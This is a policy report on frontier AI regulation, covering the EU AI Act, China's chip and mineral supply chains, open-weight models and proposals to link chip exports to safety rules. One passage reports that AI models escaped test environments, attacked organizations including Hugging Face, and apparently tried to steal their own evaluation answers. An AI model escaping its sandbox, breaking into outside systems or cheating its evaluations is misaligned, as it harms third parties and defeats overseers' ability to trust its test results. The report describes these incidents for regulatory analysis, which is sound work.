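None of these measures would bind developers in China. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 90-day delay could use up a quarter to half of that lead. The loss would be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep working with their previous model during the wait. He also wants tighter export controls on China, which would give American developers more time to spend on safety.

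## The EU AI Act: governing through the market instead of the supply chain

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers American and Chinese developers if they sell to Europeans. It is the most detailed law in force on general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of tasks. The EU's leverage comes from its 450 million consumers. Few developers train such models in Europe, the EU hosts little of the world's AI computing power, and its best-known developer, Mistral of Paris, is far smaller than the leading American laboratories.

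### How the law reaches a developer abroad

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of its business, even free of charge.

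If a Californian company trains a model in Abu Dhabi and sells access to a firm in Lisbon, it must follow the Act. Training the model in Texas or moving the headquarters to Singapore would not change this. To avoid the law, the company would have to give up its European customers.

Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Developers of such models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses it.

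A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. A frontier developer knows before training starts that it will cross the threshold, since 100,000 H100s would do so in about three days.

The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

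That second power matters because the threshold counts only training computation. A developer can train a smaller model and have it use more computation on each answer, by reasoning for longer or comparing many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations might then need only 10²⁴. The Commission could still designate such a model, but would first have to identify it.

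### The duties and the code of practice

Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, gives developers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against attack.

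Article 55 does not limit how dangerous a model may be. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept and explain why. They send the AI Office a report on each model before selling it in the EU, and usually have to bring in outside evaluators. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten.

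Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the AI Office how it does so.

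The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). A company with €10 billion in revenue could owe up to €300 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California. For companies with less than €500 million in revenue, the maximum is €15 million.

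The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose the company with €10 billion in revenue earns €2 billion of it in the EU. The largest possible fine would equal about 55 days of its EU revenue, while losing the market for a year would cost the full €2 billion. Such an order would affect only one company.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not use these powers until August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in education and biometrics, to December 2027 or August 2028, but did not change the schedule for general-purpose models.

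The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office therefore oversees ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, while national authorities generally oversee a bank's chatbot built on the same models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 developers and covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

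By then, models had attacked real organizations during tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The Next Web reported that the models were trying to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organizations during testing, and Google later disclosed a similar case involving Gemini.

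*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes discussions with developers as the Commission's "first tool of choice". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents but that the AI Office found them insufficient. In October the office sent both companies formal requests, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

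*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. At that point it had only sent them requests for information.

The AI Office has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, or about one for each developer that received a request in August. A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

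The office also depends on what developers tell it. Uuk's newsletter quotes an open letter to EU leaders arguing that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should learn to verify them, including claims about computing power. Verification is hard for the EU because most of the data centers and their rental records are elsewhere. OpenAI notified the Commission of the Hugging Face breach, but Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found that it did not report an earlier incident in May, when its models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

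### Models that are not yet on sale

Whether OpenAI had to report the May incident depends partly on a disputed exemption. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market. The exemption does not include "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as deliberate testing outside a laboratory, which does not obviously cover a model's accidental escape.

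The Commission told Soares that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 gives that reading some support, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market. On that view, the Act may not cover a model that a company never sells.

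The exemption ends when a model goes on sale. The Commission therefore has a stronger case if the model involved in an incident was already available to Europeans, as OpenAI's flagship may have been. It could also argue, as Stanciuc's sources describe, that the company had failed to assess risks in its internal research.

A company can keep its best model off the market by using it only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, concludes that it remains an open question whether the Act covers this. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, and a developer could now use a much stronger model for years to build its successors.

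A recital (an explanatory note) in the Act exempts, under certain conditions, models that a company uses only for its own internal processes. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. But the recital mainly concerns a company that builds a model into its own product. If a Californian company runs an unreleased model only in California and sells nothing based on it in the EU, the Commission would have trouble showing that the company had placed the model on the EU market. California's law applies more directly to that case because it covers internal use.

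### Products that companies held back from Europe

Companies can also delay a product in Europe or offer a weaker version there. The best-known cases so far arose from other laws.

| Product | What happened in Europe | Law behind it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked it in Italy from March 31 to April 28, 2023, after an order from the privacy regulator | Data protection (GDPR) |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Missed the May 2023 expansion to 180 countries and arrived in July 2023 | Data protection (GDPR) |
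| Meta AI | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and released a text-only version in March 2025 | Data protection (GDPR) |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Licences from September 2024 excluded companies based in the EU | Mainly data protection, although Meta blamed the "regulatory environment" |
| Apple Intelligence | Apple announced the delay in June 2024 and brought it to iPhones in the EU at the end of March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms |
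| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Launched in the United States in December 2024 and reached the EU in February 2025 | OpenAI did not name a specific law |

All of these decisions came before the duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but uncertainty about the AI Act may have contributed to some of them, especially Meta's.

Since then, the closest case to a withheld model has been Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. European officials sought access to it for months before an agreement in June 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission could not compel access at the time. Since August it has been able to demand access for an evaluation, though a developer that keeps a model out of Europe could argue that the power does not apply.

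Delay in Europe can be cheap for a developer. If European tests took two months longer than the rest of a launch, the company with €10 billion in revenue could wait everywhere or only in Europe:

Waiting everywhere: €10 billion × 2 ÷ 12 ≈ €1.7 billion in postponed sales

Waiting only in Europe: €2 billion × 2 ÷ 12 ≈ €330 million

The company would choose to delay the launch only in Europe, so the rest of the world would get the model before the European tests finished. Tests that developers run during training would not create this choice, because they would not delay the launch anywhere.

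### Whether European rules spread

The EU hoped the Act would become a model for other countries, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*. The law professor Anu Bradford named this kind of influence the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies follow European rules to sell in Europe, then apply them everywhere because making two versions costs more. Other governments may later copy the rules, sometimes because those companies ask them to.

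Bradford argued that this works when the market is large, the regulator is capable and strict, customers cannot easily move away, and the product is hard to divide into regional versions. Europe clearly meets the conditions on market size and customers, but its small evaluation unit weakens the case that its regulator is capable.

Whether a company can limit compliance to one market depends on what the rule requires. When OpenAI returned to Italy in 2023, it added an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data. Days earlier, it had given users everywhere a setting to keep their chats out of training. Companies can easily limit features by country, as the table shows. But they normally test a model once, and a fix made in response to a European evaluation would probably reach users in Japan as well.

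Some of the changes companies made for the Act are hard to confine to Europe. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data, which anyone in the world can read. The evidence on safety testing is harder to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act passed, so the code did not create those commitments, though it may have made them harder to abandon.

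Governments have copied the Act less than they copied European privacy law. Many of the countries in Kässi and Lehdonvirta's study had matched that law's limits on data transfers. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, regulates by risk, like the Act, but sets its threshold for safety duties at 10²⁶ operations, as California and New York do. The Commission does not seem to expect the Act to spread by itself. Uuk's newsletter cites a Financial Times report that the Commission is renewing its push for a global AI pact now that the American midterms have weakened President Trump.

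In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) offer a reason why copying may stall. They argue that governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote national interests, while companies try to influence whichever rules suit them. Both then have to choose between two problems, regulatory arbitrage (jurisdiction shopping) and fragmentation, in which companies must satisfy several sets of rules or skip some markets. The paper predicts that countries with similar interests will form clubs with common rules, but also that the high stakes will push governments toward isolation.

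The AI Act reduces arbitrage, because a developer gains nothing by moving abroad, but it adds to fragmentation when companies hold back products. The behavior of companies and governments also fits the argument. In July 2025 executives of large European companies asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years, and in 2026 the Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk uses. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The EU depends on American chips, so Washington could use rules on access to those chips to weaken a European safety requirement.

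### Why the EU does not use ASML

The EU has one chokepoint, ASML's lithography machines, but has not connected it to the AI Act. An EU regulation lists sensitive goods that need an export licence, and national authorities issue the licences. The Netherlands controls ASML's immersion machines under a provision that lets member states restrict unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Commission could not make those licences depend on compliance with Article 55 without a new law, and member states guard their authority over national security.

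The controls also have a different purpose. They keep military technology away from certain buyers, while the AI Act sets conditions for selling a product in Europe. If OpenAI failed to report an incident, a Dutch official would have no legal reason to block the sale of a scanner to TSMC, which had done nothing wrong.

The EU could pass a law restricting exports for this purpose. Since December 2023, its Anti-Coercion Instrument has allowed it to restrict exports in response to economic pressure from another country, so a common European export restriction is legally possible. But such a law would need broad support among governments, and the Dutch would bear most of the cost. ASML was among the companies that asked the Commission to delay the AI Act, and in September 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, becoming its largest shareholder.

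American retaliation would be a greater obstacle. ASML's EUV machines need light sources from San Diego, so Washington could stop their production. European officials have also told the United States that allies should agree on export controls together, a position they would find hard to defend if they used ASML against American developers without Washington's consent.

The Commission can directly restrict a model on sale in Europe, so it has little need to endanger Europe's own chip supply by cutting TSMC off from ASML's machines. It has little market leverage over a model that a company uses only in its American offices. ASML's machines are Europe's strongest physical leverage, but a threat to cut off TSMC over one developer's internal research would not be credible because of the risk to Europe's chip supply.

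## China's separate supply chain and open-weight models

China is trying to do every step of AI production at home so that no foreign government can cut it off. It has plenty of electricity and a chokepoint of its own in refined minerals, but it struggles with memory and lithography. Chinese developers also publish many of their strongest models as open weights, and no chip rule or European recall order can retrieve copies already downloaded.

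### Electricity and data centers

China already generates far more electricity than the United States, and in 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity. Much of the addition is solar and wind power. But even if the new plants averaged only a fifth of their maximum output, they would supply:

400 × 0.2 = 80 gigawatts

That is most of the 100 gigawatts or so that Epoch AI expects AI data centers to use worldwide by 2030.

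Ample power lets Chinese operators make up for weaker chips by running more of them. Nvidia links 72 processors into a unit in which every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384, and its next system, due in late 2026, will link up to 8,192. Epoch AI notes that the 8,192-chip system cannot connect every pair of chips at full speed, so it will work well only if the software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighboring chips. In September Huawei cut the planned size of the following system from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts blamed a shortage of production capacity and memory, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, and Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, admitted that the company could not meet demand even inside China.

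### Huawei's chips and their memory

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies more and more on SMIC to make them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. In computing power the gap is much wider, because Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 = 3.8 percent

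The top of Epoch's range is only about 6 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches 4 percent by assuming 2 million chips, and projects 2 percent in 2027 even if Huawei doubles its output. But according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned at most 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 chips with two dies each.

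SMIC is no longer the main obstacle to producing Huawei's AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them. SMIC is slow, though. Turning a blank wafer into packaged Ascend chips takes about eight months, compared with three at TSMC for similar technology, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

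Memory limits production more. Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory that Chinese factories can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

A third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of HBM before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch expects that stock to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would reach 11 percent of Nvidia's. In Epoch's optimistic case, China increases its HBM production 18-fold by the end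 of 2030, and Huawei then produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

These comparisons cover only arithmetic speed. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters when a trained model answers users, and worse on software. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Even so, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that buyers had bought the whole supply, although Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

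### Chinese lithography machines

SMIC needs immersion DUV machines for its 7-nanometer chips, and a Chinese company has begun making them. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), the manufacturer is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023. It plans about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, so replacing them at the 2027 rate would take:

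180 ÷ 20 = 9 years

China's first domestic immersion machines still need testing, and JP Morgan's analysts doubt that they are ready for high-volume production. They would also need foreign chemicals, because Chinese suppliers hold less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive resist that immersion machines use (James 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*). Japanese companies make most of the rest.

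EUV is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, Daily Sabah, 2025). The team worked under false names, and the project took parts from older ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries. The prototype has produced EUV light since early 2025 but had not made a working chip at the time of the report. Its main weakness is its optics, because the team cannot get mirrors like those Zeiss makes. The government wants working chips by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

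A Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate EUV light source in October 2026, with 90 percent Chinese parts by its own account. Its output is 15 watts, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. The ASML machines that chipmakers first used for mass production had sources of about 250 watts and could expose roughly 125 wafers an hour. If speed fell in proportion to power, a 15-watt machine would manage:

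125 × 15 ÷ 250 = 7.5 wafers an hour

Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years. Specialists in South Korea doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). One of them thinks the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

Much of the disagreement comes from forecasters predicting different things. Printing a few working chips is far easier than running a machine in a factory every day. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) therefore forecasts large-scale commercial use, based on ASML's history, and expects it in the mid-2030s for Chinese immersion machines and the late 2030s for EUV. ASML took 18 years to go from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. At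 the same pace, China's 2025 prototype would lead to commercial chips in 2043, and at twice the pace in 2034. China could well move faster than ASML, since it knows the method works and can take old machines apart, but it has to replace a network of 5,100 suppliers.

### Rare earths, gallium and the rules China copied

Chinese companies refine more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths and almost all of its gallium. Chipmaking tools use precision motors with rare-earth magnets, and manufacturers use gallium in power electronics and lasers. China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024.

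In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. Although the dispute was with Washington, the rule covered buyers everywhere, so European companies had to apply too. In June the European Association of Automotive Suppliers reported that Chinese officials had approved about a quarter of the hundreds of applications submitted since early April, and that some European plants had stopped production. Applicants also had to describe their products and customers to the Chinese government, which worried companies with trade secrets.

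On October 9, 2025, China went much further. It added five more elements and claimed authority over goods made abroad, a method the United States has long used for chips, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) observes. A magnet made in Germany would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths accounted for 0.1 percent of its value, or if its maker had used Chinese refining or magnet technology. For a magnet worth €100, the content test works out as follows:

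Chinese rule: €100 × 0.001 = €0.10 of Chinese material

Ordinary American rule for goods bound for China: €100 × 0.25 = €25 of controlled American content

The technology test resembles the foreign direct product rule. China also planned to review applications case by case if they involved chips of the 14-nanometer generation or finer, or AI with potential military uses. It would normally refuse companies on its control lists and any subsidiary they owned at least half of. Washington had adopted a similar rule on subsidiaries shortly before.

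European companies were caught between the two governments in another case that month. The Dutch government had taken control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packages about 70 percent of the chips it makes in Europe. The chips are simple and cheap, but carmakers had few replacements and warned they would have to stop production. The Dutch suspended their order in November.

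Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. China suspended the October rules for a year, before most of the provisions on foreign-made goods had taken effect, and Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries. As China's suspension neared its end, China extended it by only two months, until January 10, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

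| Chinese measure | Began | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until January 27, 2027, except for military users |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more, and for foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

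Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from Chinese state media, quoted an expert who called the second of these pauses a sign of goodwill. China announced it the week after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the two plan to meet again at a G20 summit, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). The truce is holding, but the short renewals let Beijing reconsider it every two months. Licensing continues throughout for the seven elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which the strongest heat-resistant magnets need.

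Beijing's leverage over rare earths is also temporary. The Australian company Lynas produced dysprosium at its Malaysian refinery in May 2025, and that July the American Defense Department bought a stake in the miner MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. Refineries take years to build but require no new technology, so this chokepoint will probably not last as long as the one in EUV lithography.

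China's controls on materials are access rules, and a magnet is even further removed from any AI model than an ASML scanner is. Beijing does not need minerals to influence Chinese developers, because it can regulate them directly.

### Models that anyone can download

The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published its weights on November 4. By early December it led the open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had voluntarily removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still above the previous model's 33 percent.

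Removing dangerous material from the training data probably gives better protection than teaching a finished model to refuse, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with small models trained without certain texts about biological weapons. The models remained poor at the subject even after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. But they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. Moonshot's filter also seems to have removed only part of its model's hacking skill, perhaps because learning to write good software teaches a model much of what hacking requires.

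Once the weights are public, running the model takes few chips. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80:

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, or two standard servers with eight chips each

Sixteen H100s are about 2 percent of the 750 that a data center abroad may rent to a Chinese company under the November rule. The company could also use the 750 chips to alter the model. Running for a month at 40 percent of top speed, they would perform about 8 × 10²³ operations. That is 8 percent of the computation in a training run of 10²⁵ operations, and far more than the company would need to retrain the model for a particular purpose.

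Chip rules still matter for large-scale use. Suppose sixteen chips can serve 500 people at once. A company with a million simultaneous users would need:

1,000,000 ÷ 500 × 16 = 32,000 H100s

Moonshot will also need thousands of chips to train Kimi's successor. A government that controls chips can therefore slow a mass-market service and the development of the next model, but it has almost no power over a criminal group running the current model at small scale. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face, could remove a dangerous one, but users could keep sharing their copies elsewhere. The last good opportunity to impose a safety requirement is before publication, and in Moonshot's case the Chinese government has that opportunity.

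### What Chinese law requires

China regulated AI services before most Western governments did. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing process. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and sound.

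A 2024 technical standard set numerical thresholds for the assessment. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of the harmless ones. Companies must therefore pass a numerical test before launch, which neither California nor New York requires.

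Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial rights. The tests would more reliably catch a chatbot that criticized the Communist Party than one that could help attack a power grid. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary. The binding measures cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. They do not clearly cover a company that publishes weights for foreigners to download.

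Beijing could close that gap by requiring companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights. It already has the filing system and the regulator, and Moonshot could not easily leave China, as the founders of Manus found. The requirement would hurt Chinese developers commercially, because open weights have attracted users abroad who would hesitate to send their data to a server in China.

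### Whether controls delay China or speed up its substitutes

Supporters of the controls can cite Reuters' sources on the Shenzhen project, who said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and held back Huawei's production. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are meant to limit AI computing power, not to stop the Chinese chip industry as such. GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors to train, and models in 2030 may take millions. Measured by computing power, a Chinese industry that makes more chips every year can still fall further behind, as CFR expects Huawei to do.

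Critics can cite the same project, because China began aggressively recruiting foreign-based chip engineers in 2019, the year the Dutch let the EUV licence lapse. One of the people involved told Reuters that China wanted the United States "100% kicked out of its supply chains." Epoch AI describes a similar effect in software. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips adapt their models to Huawei's, and the problems they find help Huawei improve its programs.

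The investment bank Bernstein projects that Chinese companies will supply 55 percent of China's AI chips in 2027, up from 17 percent in 2023, according to Forkast. Other analysts expect as much as 90 percent, as Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports. Such figures are weaker evidence of substitution than they appear, because the share rises whenever imports fall. Suppose Chinese factories make chips equal to one million H100s a year:

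With 4 million imported: 1 ÷ 5 = 20 percent

With 1 million imported: 1 ÷ 2 = 50 percent

The local share more than doubles even with no increase in chip production. It would be more useful to count what Chinese factories produce and identify where the parts come from.

Huawei's output in 2027 will test the memory chokepoint, because the stockpiled memory should be gone by then. If output falls toward 1 percent of Nvidia's, the level Epoch calculates for Chinese HBM alone, the chokepoint is working. If it holds at 4 percent and laboratories that take the chips apart find mostly Chinese memory, China has replaced that chokepoint years early. In lithography, whether SMIC uses Aishengna's machines to make 7-nanometer chips in volume matters more than how many machines there are.

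Bulk purchases of American chips would also indicate that Chinese companies still need them. American officials approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a House committee's count in a Reuters headline that CFR lists. If those were all H200s, they would slightly exceed Huawei's entire output for 2026. If Chinese companies choose Huawei's chips at a similar price, the chokepoint has weakened, though they could also be refusing Nvidia's chips for political reasons, since Beijing has discouraged buying them.

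None of this shows what China would have done without controls. It set up a state fund for the chip industry in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 plan the next year, well before the disputes over EUV. Researchers could help answer this by comparing tools under export control with similar tools that China could still buy freely. If Chinese manufacturers gained ground equally fast in both groups, subsidies would explain most of the progress. If they gained mainly in tools that had just come under control, the controls would explain most of it.

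The difficulty of the technology would complicate that comparison. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly in etching and deposition but make only about five lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130. Washington and The Hague have restricted all of these tools, which gave Chinese companies a reason to replace each of them. So far the controls have probably sped up substitution more in etching and deposition, where China already had capable companies, while the chokepoints in EUV and HBM have mostly held.

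## Proposals to tie chip access to safety rules

As long as China cannot replace EUV machines and HBM, the United States and its allies can decide which countries get large numbers of advanced chips. At present they mostly ask whether a buyer might help China. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed also asking whether the country receiving the chips makes AI developers follow safety rules. A developer could then not avoid a safety requirement by moving its data center abroad, because a country without the requirement would not get the chips.

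### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had written the agreed safety standards into its laws and could enforce them. Member countries would ban exports of AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries, and imports of products made with AI from those countries.

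Aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines but does not punish anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban the airlines of a country whose supervision falls short, and China and the EU have similar policies. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has to supervise them.

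Under one version of the AI standards, a certified country would license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations for a training run. The two numbers fit together, because 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed would reach that threshold in about a month:

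10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Data centers could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who trained frontier models. A small country without its own experts could ask the international organization to monitor its companies, but the country's authorities would still impose the penalties.

Countries often fail to punish a violator because each hopes that others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues would therefore make the two trade rules a condition of certification. A country that kept selling chips to an uncertified country could lose its own certificate.

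The same condition makes the system fragile, because if a country with a large market left, its trading partners would have to cut it off or lose their own certificates, and many might leave too. The import rule would also be hard to apply, because a customs officer cannot see which model a company used to write a program or design a part. Rival powers might use the monitoring to learn about each other's models, so the proposal leaves contact with companies to national regulators.

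### Chips for Peace and a non-proliferation treaty for chips

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a group of countries that would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other members, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut them. The name is adapted from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which helped lead to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, since they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other countries could join if they accepted the terms. A central organization and other members would check compliance, and the group could expel a country that broke the rules and cut it off from frontier chips and models.

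Sharing the benefits gives a poor country a reason to join even if it never hosts a data center. It might receive cheaper access to models, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. But if the group gave it chips or model weights, the country could leave and keep them. Access over the network is safer for the group because the provider can cut it off.

O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to verify compliance at an acceptable cost. Governments may also be lenient with their own leading companies, especially if they want those companies' models for national security. If China built an independent chip industry, O'Keefe expects the group would be "seriously weakened" unless it admitted China.

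Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that could support one another:

- national safety rules that apply above a threshold of training computation
- an International AI Agency that sets standards and monitors companies and data centers, as the IAEA does for nuclear plants
- a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency finds compliant
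- a joint project in which the United States, its allies and their companies train frontier models together

The Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows exports of nuclear material only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield argues that countries with safety rules would have their own reasons to refuse chips to a "compute haven", a place whose weak rules attract developers as a tax haven's low taxes attract money. Developers there could undercut companies in member countries, and an unsafe model could harm people in those countries wherever it was trained.

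Belfield also argues that the threat would last, because chips go out of date too quickly for a country to stockpile them. Huawei's experience only partly supports this. Its suppliers' stockpile of foreign memory helped keep production going for about two years after the December 2024 controls, and a developer can train several models in that time.

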